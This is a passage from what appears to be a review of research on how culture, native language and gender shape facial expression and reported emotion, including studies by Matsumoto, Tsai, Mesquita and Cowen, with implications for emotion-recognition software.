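The Olympic research in the previous section avoids some of these problems because each athlete serves as their own comparison. In *The Thrill of Victory and the Agony of Defeat*, Matsumoto and Willingham (2006) coded the faces of judo competitors from 35 countries at the end of medal matches in Athens in 2004. According to KCUR (2017), the first expressions they shared, recorded by a high-speed camera, were smiles from the winners and sad or blank faces from the losers.

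Matsumoto, Willingham and Olide (2009), in *Sequential Dynamics of Culturally Moderated Facial Expressions of Emotion*, linked the masking that followed athletes' first reactions to less urban countries as well as collectivist ones. According to *The Psychologist*, athletes dampened an expression faster than they covered it with a different one. Matsumoto's team suggest that structures deep in the brain trigger the first reaction and that the motor cortex then modifies it. The timing fits that idea, but the team filmed faces and did not record brain activity.

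The athletes' first expressions were alike, which is hard to explain if their feelings differed from the outset, but this doesn't prove that their feelings stayed alike. An athlete who stops smiling after two seconds may be hiding joy, or may already be thinking about the opponent's disappointment. Even the first expressions were made in front of an opponent, a referee and a crowd, so they weren't private.

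Display rules do not always make people from collectivist cultures less expressive. Gallant and colleagues summarise a related study of 140 sighted and blind athletes. Displays of pride after a win were consistent across cultures, but athletes from individualist countries, which value self-expression, showed weaker displays of shame after a loss.

Their review also contains evidence about how early culture takes effect. In one experiment, 163 three-year-old girls looked at pleasant and unpleasant pictures and smelled vinegar. European American girls smiled more than Chinese American girls and girls in China. Chinese girls adopted by American families made more disgusted faces than girls in China, which points to upbringing rather than ancestry. In another study, 149 children under four played a matching game with coloured stickers, and Japanese children showed less pride, shame and sadness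 than European American and African American children.

Such young children may already have learned to hide pride. They may also feel less of it, if the adults around them treat success as less important. The recordings cannot separate these possibilities. A study of 81 eight-year-old boys comes closer to isolating a display rule. Chinese boys smiled more intensely when they played a computer game as part of a team than when they played alone, and Dutch boys did not. The film experiment was supposed to show this kind of cultural difference in how company affects expression.

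### Asking people about the rules

Researchers now often study display rules by questionnaire. Matsumoto and colleagues published the broadest such study in 2008, with more than 5,000 respondents in 32 countries. They asked what a person should do when feeling a given emotion towards various other people. Respondents in more individualist countries favoured expressing emotions more openly overall, particularly positive ones. Across countries, people thought it more acceptable to show feelings to those close to them than to outsiders.

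Crivelli and Fridlund object that this changes the subject. Display rules began as a mechanism that intervenes between an emotion and the face, whereas a questionnaire records what people believe their culture allows. Those beliefs agree with what the athletes did, but people can endorse a rule and break it, or follow one they can't state. The survey is therefore much better evidence that norms differ than it is for the theory of how norms act on the face.

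### What people want to feel

Display rules change how people express a feeling without changing the feeling itself. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai argues that culture also shapes the feelings people want to have, which she calls ideal affect. In *Do Our Emotions Have a Culture?*, Naudet (2026) interviews Tsai and Batja Mesquita, and says Tsai mainly compares North American and East Asian settings.

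In 2006 Tsai, Brian Knutson and Helene Fung published a direct test. They asked European American, Asian American and Hong Kong Chinese students how often they would ideally like to have various feelings and how often they actually had them. European Americans valued excited, enthusiastic states more than the Hong Kong students did, and calm, peaceful states less. Asian Americans valued both kinds.

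The feelings students wanted to have differed from those they reported having, and culture had more influence on the feelings they wanted. Ideal affect is therefore good evidence that cultures set different emotional goals, but only indirect evidence that their members feel different things. Different goals could still lead to recognition errors. Someone whose idea of a good mood is calm may show little expression when content, and software trained to recognize happiness from broad grins could score that face as neutral.

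An earlier experiment by Tsai's group, which Gallant and colleagues include in their review, found little difference in expression between Hmong Americans and European Americans reliving strong emotions. Fifty Hmong American and 48 European American students recalled times when they had felt happiness, love, pride, anger, disgust and sadness. The one difference was that fewer Hmong Americans, while reliving happiness, smiled with only their lips, leaving the muscles around the eyes still. Ekman regards that smile as unrelated to enjoyment, so in his view the groups differed in a social gesture. Fridlund rejects the distinction between felt and unfelt smiles, which would mean that the result gives no information about enjoyment.

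### Emotions between people

Mesquita's claim goes further than Tsai's. She argues that emotions take shape in relationships and help form them, and are not simply states inside a person. For example, when she moved to the United States from the Netherlands, where she grew up, people's constant praise and thanks made her uneasy. As she explains to Naudet, Americans want to make one another feel special. The Dutch assume that nobody is more special than anyone else, so praise embarrasses them and they have no set way to answer it.

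Display rules don't describe this case well, because Mesquita felt uncomfortable and wasn't hiding the pleasure an American would have felt. Ekman's theory can explain the example another way. He accepts that cultures differ in which events set off an emotion, such as which foods disgust people, but he thinks the underlying theme is constant, so disgust always concerns something repulsive. On this view, praise triggers embarrassment in one country and pleasure in another, but each emotion is the same everywhere. Mesquita thinks the nature of embarrassment depends partly on its social effects, so it may not be quite the same emotion in a society where it smooths relations as in one where it looks like weakness.

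An anecdote can't settle the disagreement, which is partly about what to count as the emotion. But one testable consequence of Mesquita's approach is that people who assume an emotion belongs to a situation among people should look at the others present when judging it. *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* describes a 2008 experiment in which Takahiko Masuda, Mesquita and colleagues showed Japanese and American participants cartoons of a central figure in a crowd. The crowd's expressions only sometimes matched the central figure's. The surrounding faces influenced how the Japanese participants judged the central figure, while the Americans largely ignored them. Most face-reading software cuts out one face and discards the rest of the picture, so it also leaves out the surrounding faces.

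### Reactions to 2,185 videos

The largest direct comparison of feelings and facial expressions supports the view that culture changes mostly what people show. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, used 2,185 short clips of subjects such as births, funerals, accidents, practical jokes and pets. Participants watched at home while their webcams recorded 45,231 reactions. For each clip, they chose from 34 emotions and rated the strength of each choice from 1 to 100. A smaller group rated valence and arousal instead. The English-language survey had 1,332 participants, mostly from North America and Europe, and the Japanese one had 61.

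Clips that amused or frightened one group tended to do the same to the other. After correction for disagreement within each group, the correlation between English and Japanese ratings was 0.92 for amusement and 0.89 for joy, where 1 means the ratings rise and fall together perfectly.

Amusement and joy often occur together, so counting matched words would exaggerate how many distinct feelings the groups shared. Cowen and colleagues dealt with this by looking for shared combinations of emotions. Let *X* be a table of average ratings in English, with a row for each clip and a column for each emotion, and let *Y* be the same table in Japanese. The analysis finds the set of weights *α* that maximises

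Cov(*Xα*, *Yα*),

which is the combination of emotions that varies most strongly in step across the two tables. It then looks for further combinations at right angles to those already found. The researchers kept a combination only if it also held for participants they had left out of the calculation. They ended up with 21, including awkwardness, relief, boredom and triumph.

American raters and a neural network scored the facial expressions in each recording, producing 102 measures. The researchers then trained a statistical model to use viewers' faces to predict the average feelings each clip had aroused. The table gives the correlation between predicted and reported feelings. For the last column, the researchers first adjusted each measure for how strongly people in each country usually expressed it, by subtracting the country's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

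| Model trained on | Tested on | Faces as scored | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | United States | 0.70 | |
| Japan | United States | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Japan | Japan | 0.80 | |
| United States | Japan | 0.01 | 0.67 |

A model trained on American faces was useless on Japanese ones until the adjustment was applied, after which it did nearly as well as a model trained in Japan. The researchers estimated that the adjustment raised the share of facial meaning common to both countries from 16% to 81%. Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were more than 60% stronger in the North American and European group than in Japan. The adjustment made almost no difference among the United States, Canada, Britain, Poland and Portugal.

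### One viewer and the average viewer

The correlations of 0.70 and 0.80 apply to averages over many viewers. When only one viewer's face was used for each clip, the correlation with the average viewer's feelings fell to 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan.

Some of the change in a viewer's expression from clip to clip is shared with the group. For example, most people smile at a laughing baby. The rest is particular to the viewer, who may dislike babies, have a still face or be squinting at the screen. Cowen and colleagues estimated the shared part by pairing people at random and checking how far their reactions to the same clips agreed. For the aspects of expression that helped to predict feelings, one American's reaction captured 14.5% of the variance in the average American reaction, while the equivalent figure for Japanese participants was 3.1%. The square roots of these shares,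 0.38 and 0.18, limit how well even a perfect model could predict the average feeling from one person's face.

Averaging helps because individual quirks cancel out. If one person captures a share *s*, then *N* people together capture

*Ns* / (*Ns* + 1 − *s*).

Reactions from six Americans are enough to capture half the variance, while in Japan it takes 32 people. The study averaged only 5.6 Japanese reactions per clip, which by this formula capture about 15% of the variance. The Japanese figure of 0.80 is therefore an estimate for a very large audience rather than an observed value.

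The Japanese share may be so small because a faint common smile is easily lost among individual differences of ordinary size. The American raters and the neural network, which was trained on labels by English speakers in India, may also have missed regularities that Japanese raters would have seen. The researchers found no sign of racial bias in the ratings and confirmed that Japanese faces physically moved less, which supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

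People also feel different things in response to the same clip. When the researchers compared each person's face with that person's own report, about 70% of the experience that expressions could explain was unique to the individual. For the remainder, the article's text reports that 24% was shared with people in the other country and the person's own culture added 6%, but a figure caption gives 19% and 11%. In either case, a person's country explained much less than individual differences did.

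### Weaker faces or weaker feelings?

Cowen and colleagues attribute the fainter Japanese expressions to "display tendencies", their term for display rules that allows for differences between individuals. But their data are also consistent with Japanese participants having felt the emotions less strongly. A correlation compares patterns regardless of overall strength, so it would still be perfect if Japanese participants had felt exactly half as much amusement as Americans at every clip. The adjustment for intensity can't reveal such a difference either, because it removes each country's average level before the comparison. The study shows that the same clips arouse the same kinds of feeling in both groups, but not that the feelings are equally strong.

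Valence ratings in the two languages had a correlation of 0.74, but arousal ratings had a correlation of −0.07, which means the two groups did not agree on which clips were stirring and which were calming. This could be because the cultures value excitement differently, as Tsai's work would suggest, or because the groups understood the question differently. The evidence is also weak, because the Japanese survey collected fewer than one arousal rating per clip on average.

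The findings are puzzling because Ekman's students made the same faces in both countries when they watched the film alone. Cowen's participants were also alone, but the Japanese expressions were much weaker. One possible reason is that Ekman's camera was hidden, while Cowen's participants knew that someone would see them on the webcam. Cowen's team had also told them to use their faces expressively, so that others could understand their feelings. The team added this instruction after people in a trial run said they had been suppressing their reactions. It made the reactions more like a performance, and Japanese and American participants may have had different ideas of what an expressive face looks like. Cowen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't call the reactions truly spontaneous.

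The other limits mostly concern how far the result generalizes. Only 61 online workers, who watched an average of 274 clips each, represented Japan. The researchers chose a method suited to finding dimensions that cultures share, and they note that another approach might have found dimensions on which cultures differ. Watching a clip doesn't involve interacting with a boss, customer or relative, so the study leaves out most of the situations that interest Mesquita. Several authors worked at Hume AI or Google, so the commercial interests behind Cowen's other studies apply here too. A replication with several hundred Japanese participants, Japanese raters and no instruction to be expressive would address most of these concerns.

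### What people's own reports can settle

Every claim about feelings in this debate depends on what people report. Crivelli and Fridlund point out that the usual substitutes for these reports depend on them too. A film counts as frightening because earlier viewers said it frightened them, and a racing heart counts as a sign of fear because people who reported fear had racing hearts.

Reports are still good evidence about patterns. If people in two countries use their words for disgust for the same hundred clips and their words for joy for a different hundred, their feelings very likely have something in common. In *Antecedents of and Reactions to Emotions in the United States and Japan*, Matsumoto, Kudoh and colleagues also found large similarities between the two countries in what arouses emotions and how people react.

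The strength of a feeling is much harder to compare. Suppose an American rates her anger at 60 out of 100 and a Japanese participant rates his at 40. He may be less angry, or he may use the scale more cautiously or think it immodest to claim a strong feeling, even in an anonymous survey. Ekman's reason for ignoring his students' questionnaires applies here too, because rules about showing emotion can also affect how people report it. Adding participants would make the difference in ratings more certain, but it wouldn't explain the difference.

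Cultures clearly differ in how strongly people show some emotions and in what they think it proper to show. They also differ in which feelings people seek and in what a given event, such as praise, makes them feel. It is still unclear whether the same event, understood in the same way, feels weaker in one culture than in another, and self-report alone is unlikely to settle the question. A developer can avoid part of this problem by training a system on each group's own reports, so that it predicts what people would say they feel. But those reports depend on words, and "anger" and its translations may not refer to the same range of feelings.

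## How does native language affect emotion?

People report their feelings using the words their language has, and languages divide up emotions differently. *The cultural evolution of emotion* (Lindquist et al., 2022) cites research that found a rough equivalent of "fear" in only 22% of languages and of "surprise" in only 13%. The true figures are probably higher, because dictionaries of small languages are incomplete. A language's word for fear may also cover feelings that an English speaker would call something else.

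### One word for two emotions

Linguists call it colexification when a language uses one word for two related concepts, as English does with "upset", which can mean angry or distressed. Joshua Jackson and colleagues used colexification to compare emotion words in 2,474 languages, according to *The Meaning of Emotion* (2019), from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History. They checked which pairs of 24 emotion concepts shared a word in each language. If many languages in a family use one word for two emotions, their speakers probably treat the two as close in meaning.

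Language families varied widely in which emotions they grouped under one word. Parkinson (2023), in *Cross-Cultural Calibration of Words and Emotions*, adds that languages spoken near one another had more similar patterns, as expected if meanings spread through contact and shared history. Only two distinctions were consistent. Languages rarely use one word for both a pleasant and an unpleasant emotion, such as joy and anger, or for both a highly aroused and a calm one.

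Languages can differ in which emotions they group under one word. In the Sirkhi dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, *dard* covers both anxiety and grief. It can describe what a woman feels when her son is late coming home through a snowstorm, and what another feels when her son has died. English speakers would call the first woman anxious and the second grieving.

This doesn't mean that Dargwa speakers confuse the two feelings. English speakers call both an angry person and a distressed one "upset" and still know the difference. Jackson's team also worked from a list of concepts with English names, so their method could easily miss distinctions that English doesn't make. Malagasy, spoken in Madagascar, has several of these, including one between two kinds of anger that a single entry for "anger" would merge. Parkinson describes research by Scheidecker, whose informants had one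 set of words for anger between unrelated people of the same sex and age group, and another for a senior's anger at a disobedient junior. One informant said he was less likely to hold back from hitting someone when he felt the first kind.

Some groupings of emotion words recur across languages. In a 1987 study that Parkinson also describes, 100 American psychology students sorted 135 emotion words into piles by meaning. The piles formed six clusters: affection, happiness, depression, anger, fear and amazement. The same researchers later found similar clusters in Indonesian. Researchers have tended to find larger differences in societies less like the United States.

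### Feelings without a name

The anthropologist Catherine Lutz studied one such society on Ifaluk, an atoll in Micronesia. According to Peaceful Societies, an online archive of research, the islanders use *song* only for anger at something they morally condemn. They have other words for annoyance at being ill and for irritation at repeated minor frustrations. An English speaker who can't board her flight can say she is angry whatever the reason. An Ifaluk speaker could presumably use *song* if the airline had knowingly sold her seat twice, but not if a storm had closed the airport.

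Another Ifaluk word, *fago*, combines compassion, affection and sadness. The University of Geneva's *Emotions of the World, a World of Emotions* describes it as a response to the suffering or vulnerability of a loved one, especially someone of lower rank. An annotator who had to choose between "love" and "sadness" would lose part of the meaning. Languages also differ in whether they separate emotion from thought. Fox (2018), in *Expressions of Austronesian Thought and Emotions*, quotes Lutz's explanation that *nunuwan* covers both thought and emotion, which islanders traditionally located in the gut.

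Robert Levy spent two years in Tahiti and the neighbouring islands in the early 1960s. According to Gizmodo's *Can You Feel Something If You Don't Have a Word for It?*, he became known for reporting that Tahitians had no word for grief. They felt the loss when someone died, but described themselves as feeling sick. Levy called feelings with so little vocabulary "hypocognised" and contrasted them with "hypercognised" feelings, which a culture names and classifies in detail. Fox lists anger, shame and fear as the hypercognised feelings in Tahiti.

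Lacking a word for a feeling doesn't show that people lack the feeling, and Levy's account supports this objection, since the Tahitians he described did feel loss. NSM Approach, a website about a method of comparing word meanings, summarises a version of the dispute from Malaysia. Followers of the linguist Anna Wierzbicka argue that psychologists are wrong to apply concepts such as anger and depression to cultures whose words don't match them. Critics answer that people in those cultures have such feelings and so must have the concepts. Wierzbicka's followers reply that a similar concept need not be the same one.

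Lacking a word for grief still changed how people in Tahiti understood the feeling. A grieving person who thinks she is ill may look for a cure rather than company. If a researcher asked her how she felt, she would report sickness, and a system trained on such reports would learn nothing about grief.

A language's vocabulary doesn't show how much the language affects its speakers' emotions. Parkinson points out that there is no obvious way to tell whether *Schadenfreude* names a distinct feeling or just ordinary pleasure that occurs when someone disliked suffers. He also stresses that people use emotion words to get things done. Telling a friend "I'm angry with you" invites an apology as well as describing a state. A language may therefore have many words for anger because its speakers have many kinds of quarrel to manage, whether or not they feel many kinds of anger.

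### Do words change how people see faces?

Experiments can test the narrower question of whether emotion words affect how people perceive faces. Yucatec Maya, a language of Mexico, has no separate words for disgust and anger. Sauter, Le Guen and Haun (2011), in *Categorical perception of emotional expressions does not require lexical categories*, compared Yucatec Maya speakers with German speakers, who have a word for each.

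The test used blends of two expressions. People usually find it easier to tell two blended faces apart when a different emotion dominates each than when the same emotion dominates both. If this difference depended on having separate words for anger and disgust, Maya speakers shouldn't show it. They did, and Medical Xpress (2011) reports that they performed the same as the Germans. This is strong evidence that people can see an emotion as distinct without having a word for it. But annotators need to know what an expression means, which is harder than telling two faces apart.

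Experiments suggest that words help people sort facial expressions into categories. *Language access differentially alters functional connectivity during emotion perception across cultures* (Leshin, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reviews several. In one, people who had learned to pair nonsense words with chimpanzees' facial movements saw sharp boundaries between faces that varied gradually. In others, people who had just read an emotion word judged faces faster and saw them as closer to the typical expression of that emotion.

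Researchers can also make a word temporarily harder to use by having people repeat it until it loses its meaning. People then judge emotional faces more slowly and less accurately. *Effects of emotion words activation and satiation on facial expression perception* (2023) found that this repetition hindered the perception of disgusted faces, which relied on words more than the perception of happy faces did. This makes sense because smiles are easy to tell from unpleasant faces.

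According to Doyle and colleagues (2021), infants show little sign of sorting faces into distinct emotions, and children's ability to do so is linked to learning words such as "anger" and "sadness". But children who learn words early may be quicker at reading faces for other reasons.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Sauter argues in *Is There a Role for Language in Emotion Perception?* that perception, concepts and language work fairly independently, and that language therefore isn't the foundation of emotion perception. A word could still affect which emotion people see in an ambiguous face. It could also change the answer they give without changing what they see, and most of these experiments have trouble distinguishing these effects.

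### The word "disgust" in the scanner

Leshin and colleagues looked for effects of emotion words on brain activity in people from two cultures. They scanned 21 white Americans and 15 people who had grown up in mainland China and had lived in the United States for an average of 18 months. Participants watched runs of 40 faces, all of white women posing either anger or disgust as Americans typically show them. Before each run, they saw either the matching English word or a row of Xs for two seconds. They didn't have to name the emotion or do anything else.

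The researchers measured functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in two brain regions rises and falls together. After seeing the word "disgust", the participants raised in China showed weaker connectivity between the left inferior frontal gyrus, which helps retrieve word meanings, and regions associated with seeing faces, understanding words and thinking about other people's minds. The white Americans showed no such change, and the word "anger" had no effect in either group.

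One explanation is that the faces were less familiar to the Chinese participants, so the word made the expressions easier for them to interpret. Leshin and colleagues call this speculative. Lindquist, the senior author, is more confident in the Scimex press release *Our cultural upbringing changes how we read others' emotional facial expressions*, where she describes the Chinese participants' brains as "likely working harder" without the word.

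Connectivity can't confirm that because it is a statistical relationship, which doesn't show whether one region controls another or what a person is thinking. Participants also didn't have to identify the expressions, so the study can't show whether the word made them better at recognising disgust.

The result may not be reliable either. The sample was small, and the team hadn't predicted which emotion would show an effect. They tested two words with three starting regions, and only one of the six combinations showed an effect. The supplement, *Whole-brain and Regional Brain Activation Results*, reports that the words had no detectable effect on activity in any region, which the researchers attributed to the sample size.

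The design also leaves the cause unclear. All the words were English and all the faces were white, so the Chinese participants were reading a second language and looking at people from another group. Repeating the experiment with Mandarin words and Chinese faces would help separate the effects of upbringing, language and familiarity. In the press release, Leshin concludes that software for reading emotions from faces must account for cultural variation. That is sensible advice, but this study supports it only weakly.

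### Feeling in a first and a later language

Many people will speak or write to emotion-recognition systems in a second language. Bilingual people often say that their first language carries more feeling. *Affective processing in bilingual speakers* (Pavlenko, 2012) describes surveys of bilingual people, the largest of which Pavlenko and Jean-Marc Dewaele ran online from 2001 to 2003 with 1,579 people who had 75 first languages. In an analysis of the responses, nearly half thought "I love you" had more weight in their first language. People also rated swearwords in that language as more emotional and used it more often to express anger.

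The respondents were volunteers; 71% were women and more than a quarter had doctorates. They also answered in English, which may have affected how they described their other languages. In a smaller experiment in Belgium, 64 people rated advertising slogans in French and Dutch and found them more emotional in whichever language they had learned first. The difference therefore didn't come from one language sounding warmer than the other.

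Researchers can check what people say about their emotions by measuring skin conductance. Emotional arousal makes the skin sweat slightly, and electrodes on the fingertips detect the change within a second or two. *Taboo words and reprimands elicit greater autonomic reactivity* (Harris, Ayçiçegi and Gleason, 2003) tested 32 Turkish speakers living in the United States. Their skin conductance responses to taboo words and childhood reprimands, such as "Shame on you!", were stronger in Turkish than in English. Several participants said they could hear family members scolding them in their heads.

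Later experiments by Harris, who now publishes as Caldwell-Harris, and her colleagues gave less consistent results, which Pavlenko reviews.

| Participants | Material | Language with the stronger skin response |
|---|---|---|
| 70 Turkish speakers in Turkey who learned English after age 12 | Emotional phrases | Turkish |
| 21 Spanish speakers who learned English in childhood but still spoke Spanish better | Reprimands | Spanish |
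| 15 Spanish speakers who learned English early and spoke it better | Reprimands and other emotional phrases | Similar in both |
| 64 Mandarin speakers who learned English at various ages | Reprimands | Similar in both |
| 45 Turkish speakers in Turkey | True and false statements read aloud | English |

The first experiment in the table answers the concern that Turkish might have been more arousing in the 2003 study simply because participants were surprised to hear it in an American laboratory. The last experiment shows the method's main weakness, which is that skin conductance measures arousal but not its cause. The Turkish speakers rated their lies in Turkish as more strongly felt, but their skin reacted more to English, whether they were lying or not. The researchers think that reading aloud in a weaker language made them anxious, and skin conductance alone can't be used to separate this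 anxiety from guilt about lying.

The Mandarin speakers' reports also differed from their skin responses. They rated reprimands as more emotional in Mandarin, but their skin reacted about equally in both languages. Either people's beliefs about their languages are partly wrong, or skin conductance doesn't reflect everything they feel.

Caldwell-Harris (2014), in *Emotionality differences between a native and foreign language*, attributes much of the variation to how people learn a language. Children hear their first language while being comforted, praised and scolded, so its phrases become linked with the emotions they feel then. A language learned in a classroom lacks such links, but it can acquire them if the speaker later argues, flirts and raises children in it. This explanation fits the Spanish speakers in the table. It also fits research summarised in *Native and non-native language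 contexts differently modulate mood-driven electrodermal activity* (2022) showing that the gap in skin responses is typical of people who learned a second language through formal teaching and often absent in those who picked it up socially.

The emotional links to a native language can also be painful. Pavlenko describes an analysis of interviews with 35 German Jews who had emigrated to English-speaking countries before the Second World War. Those who left last, after the persecution had become most violent, had lost the most German, regardless of their age when they left or how much they had used the language since.

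Other methods have produced conflicting results too. An early study found that Spanish–English bilinguals remembered emotional words especially well only in their first language, but several later studies did not replicate this. In another common test, people name the colour of a printed word while ignoring its meaning, which tends to take longer when the word is emotional. In *Neurocognitive mechanisms of emotional interference in native and foreign languages* (2024), proficient bilinguals showed no detectable effect of emotion on this task, although emotional words in their first language produced stronger activity in some brain regions.

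*Effect of culture relatedness on affective neural responses to words* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) even found a difference in the opposite direction. The study recorded electrical activity in the brains of 34 Mandarin speakers at a British university. An early response associated with attention to emotion distinguished positive from neutral words in English, but not in Mandarin. The positive words were mild, such as "lotus flower", and averaged about 1 on a scale from −3 to 3. A mother's reprimand is a much better test of whether a first language has special force. Lu and colleagues still consider the evidence that a second language has weaker emotional force to be strong overall, though not uniform.

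### Translating a label or questionnaire

These differences cause errors when researchers translate emotion labels. Suppose Dargwa-speaking annotators read 200 messages, half from people in mourning and half from people who are anxious, and label them all *dard*. A translator then translates every label as "grief". A system that distinguished grief from anxiety perfectly would score 50%, because its 100 "anxiety" answers would not match the translated labels.

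Translators often check their work by having someone else translate it back into the original language, but *song* could come back as "anger" every time even though the two words cover different situations. A better check is to describe a range of situations to speakers of both languages and ask which word they would use for each. Researchers should also keep the original labels alongside the translations. In their imitation study, Brooks and colleagues went further and learned what people in each country meant by their own words before comparing any translations.

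Replacing emotion words with scales for valence and arousal avoids some mismatches, since almost all languages seem to mark those two distinctions. But people may still use the scales differently. English and Japanese arousal ratings didn't agree in the video study by Cowen and colleagues.

Bilingual people may answer questions about their emotions differently in each language, even if the translation is perfect. In a 2010 study that Pavlenko describes, 19 Spanish–English bilinguals with post-traumatic stress disorder rated their symptoms in both languages. They reported more frequent and more intense symptoms in Spanish, their native language, regardless of the order in which they did the ratings. The sample is small, and the study can't show which ratings were more accurate. But a clinic that used only the English form would have recorded milder illness in the same patients.

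Limited vocabulary can have a similar effect. In *Understanding Love in the L1 and the Additional Language*, Agustín Llach (2025) asked 66 teenagers in Spain with fairly basic English to list words related to *amor* and to "love". They produced significantly more words in Spanish. Someone who writes to an airline in basic English may have only "bad" or "not happy" for a feeling she could describe precisely in her native language, and software that reads her message could not recover the missing detail.

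Anyone who collects self-reports of emotion should record which language each person used and, if possible, when and how they learned it. People should be able to answer in the language they prefer, but if one group answers in its first language and another in its second, a difference in reported intensity may come from the languages rather than the feelings. Asking some bilingual people the same questions in both languages, in varying order, would give an estimate of this effect's size.

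## How do gender, company and social position change expression?

Gender, company and social position can affect what people express, even when they share a culture and a native language. If a clerk cancels two travellers' flight, one may smile where the other does not, and either may behave differently with a friend nearby or with a junior employee across the desk. A person's gender or race can also affect what others think they see, so the clerk may see more anger in one traveller's face than in the other's even if both faces have moved in the same way.

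### Smiling and gender

Psychologists have studied smiling more than any other gender difference in expression. LaFrance, Hecht and Paluck (2003), in *The Contingent Smile*, combined 448 comparisons from 162 research reports. Women and teenage girls smiled more than men and teenage boys, by an average of *d* = 0.41. This statistic is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, *s*, which measures how much people within a group vary:

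*d* = (women's average − men's average) / *s*.

If smiling follows a bell curve in both groups, a *d* of 0.41 means that a randomly chosen woman will smile more than a randomly chosen man about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Gender is therefore a poor guide to how much any one person will smile.

The gender gap in smiling also depends on the setting. It was larger when something made people conscious of how men or women ought to behave, when the situation had no clear rules, and when emotions, particularly negative ones, were prominent. It was also larger when people could see a camera or were asked to talk about themselves, and smaller in jobs and roles with rules about how much to smile. A data set of volunteers talking about themselves to a webcam may therefore contain a larger gender difference than exists among airline desk staff.

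Psychologists tested whether observers record more smiles from women because they expect to. They led some coders to expect that women would smile more and others to expect no difference. The expectation didn't affect the scores, and women smiled more than men in every condition. The gap was larger when coders rated smiling than when they counted smiles, so its size depends partly on how researchers measure it.

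Coaching at Work's *Give us a smile* describes a study of 2,106 people in several countries, including France, Germany and China, in which women smiled more often and men frowned more often. Software coded the expressions, so some of the difference in frowning could come from how the software measures men's and women's brows.

Women also cry more than men, and Fischer and LaFrance conclude in *What Drives the Smile and the Tear* that this gap varies with the social and emotional context. In *Culture and Crying* (2011), van Hemert, van de Vijver and Vingerhoets found larger gender differences in crying in richer and more democratic countries. Biology may contribute to the gap, but it can't easily explain why the gap varies with a country's wealth and politics. People in some countries may be freer to cry, or to admit it to a researcher.

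### Small differences in childhood

The gap is much smaller in children. Chaplin and Aldao (2013), in *Gender Differences in Emotion Expression in Children*, pooled 555 comparisons from 166 studies of 21,709 children, from infants to adolescents. They measured differences with *g*, which is *d* corrected for small samples. Girls showed slightly more positive emotion (0.08) and slightly more sadness, anxiety and similar emotions (0.10). Boys showed slightly more anger and similar outward-directed emotions (0.09). A difference of 0.08 means a randomly chosen girl shows more positive emotion than a randomly chosen boy about 52% of the time.

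The differences behind these averages vary with age. The difference in positive emotion grew to 0.20 in middle childhood and 0.28 in adolescence. Boys showed more anger and related emotions as toddlers and preschoolers (0.17) and in middle childhood (0.13), but by adolescence girls showed more (0.27), contrary to the stereotype of the angry boy and the placid girl.

Gender differences also depended on who was present. They were smaller when children were with their parents. The difference in positive emotion was larger with unfamiliar adults, and the difference in anger was larger when children were with other children or alone. This pattern suggests that girls learn to be pleasant to strangers, although learning may not be the only cause. Infants showed no gender difference in positive emotion or anger, but infant girls showed somewhat more sadness and anxiety than boys, which could reflect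 temperament or how adults treat them from very early on.

Chaplin cautions in a later article that most of the evidence for her account of how these differences develop comes from white, middle-class children in the United States. *From Developmental Timing to Clinical Visibility* (2026) interprets them as differences in expressive style rather than emotional capacity, and points out that a child can be very distressed but show little of it.

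### European Americans and Hmong Americans

Few researchers have measured faces, feelings and bodily responses in men and women from more than one ethnic group. Chentsova-Dutton and Tsai (2007) did so in *Gender differences in emotional response among European Americans and Hmong Americans*, with the 98 students discussed in the section on culture and feeling. Half were women. Each student sat alone, described a strong emotional event to an interviewer over an intercom, and then relived it for up to two minutes while a hidden camera recorded their face.

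While reliving happiness and love, more women than men gave what the researchers call social smiles, which move only the lips. Men and women didn't differ detectably in expressions of anger, disgust or sadness, or in how often they gave smiles that also raised the cheeks while reliving happiness. Ekman would attribute the women's extra social smiles to politeness, and Fridlund would again disagree.

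The women's reports and skin conductance differed from what their faces showed. The women reported more intense anger and love than the men did, and their skin conductance rose more during anger, sadness, happiness and pride. A system that detected only angry faces would have missed the difference in reported anger.

Chentsova-Dutton and Tsai expected smaller gender differences among Hmong Americans, because Hmong culture encourages more emotional restraint, but the gender gap did not differ significantly between the two groups. This is weak evidence that the gaps are similar, because each combination of gender and ethnicity included only about 25 people, too few to detect anything but a large difference. The Hmong American students had also grown up largely in the United States and identified more with American culture than with Hmong culture.

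Other comparisons did find that gender differences vary by ethnicity. Chentsova-Dutton and Tsai cite an experiment in which gender differences in reported emotion and facial expression appeared among European American students but not among African American students. In LaFrance's analyses, the gender gap in smiling was larger among European Americans than among Asians. The gap may run in the same direction in many groups, but developers can't assume it is the same size in each.

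### Feelings at the time and feelings remembered

Women often report stronger emotions than men, but the difference depends on when researchers ask. In *Are Women the "More Emotional" Sex?* (1998), Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues first asked people to describe how emotional they were in general, and women described themselves as more emotional than men did. The same people then rated their feelings right after their social interactions for a week, and the average ratings of men and women didn't differ.

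A likely explanation is that people can't remember every feeling they have had, so they fill the gaps with beliefs about themselves and their gender. Robinson, Johnson and Shields (1998), in *The Gender Heuristic and the Database*, found a similar pattern with a competitive word game. Reports were more stereotypical from people who answered after a delay or only imagined playing than from players who answered at the time.

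Stereotypes don't explain everything, though. Americans stereotype men as angrier, but the women in Chentsova-Dutton and Tsai's experiment reported more anger than the men immediately after reliving an event that had angered them. Reliving an event depends on memory, so these reports are partly ratings of the moment and partly recollections.

In 1998 Ann Kring and Albert Gordon showed students films that aroused emotions such as sadness, fear and happiness. Women's faces were more expressive, but men and women reported similar feelings in the moment. Men's skin conductance rose more during the films that aroused fear and anger, the opposite of what Chentsova-Dutton and Tsai found when people relived events. The evidence that women show more emotion is therefore much firmer than the evidence that they feel more. Self-reports used as reference labels are more likely to reflect gender stereotypes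 if they cover the past month rather than the past minute.

### The effect of company

People change their expressions when someone else is present, which psychologists call an audience effect. Robert Kraut and Robert Johnston demonstrated it at a bowling alley for *Social and Emotional Messages of Smiling* (1979). Bowlers seldom smiled while facing the pins, even after a good roll, but often smiled once they turned round to their friends. In 1995 José-Miguel Fernández-Dols and María-Angeles Ruiz-Belda reported that 22 gold medallists at the 1992 Olympics described themselves as intensely happy throughout the medal ceremony but smiled mostly while interacting with officials and the public.

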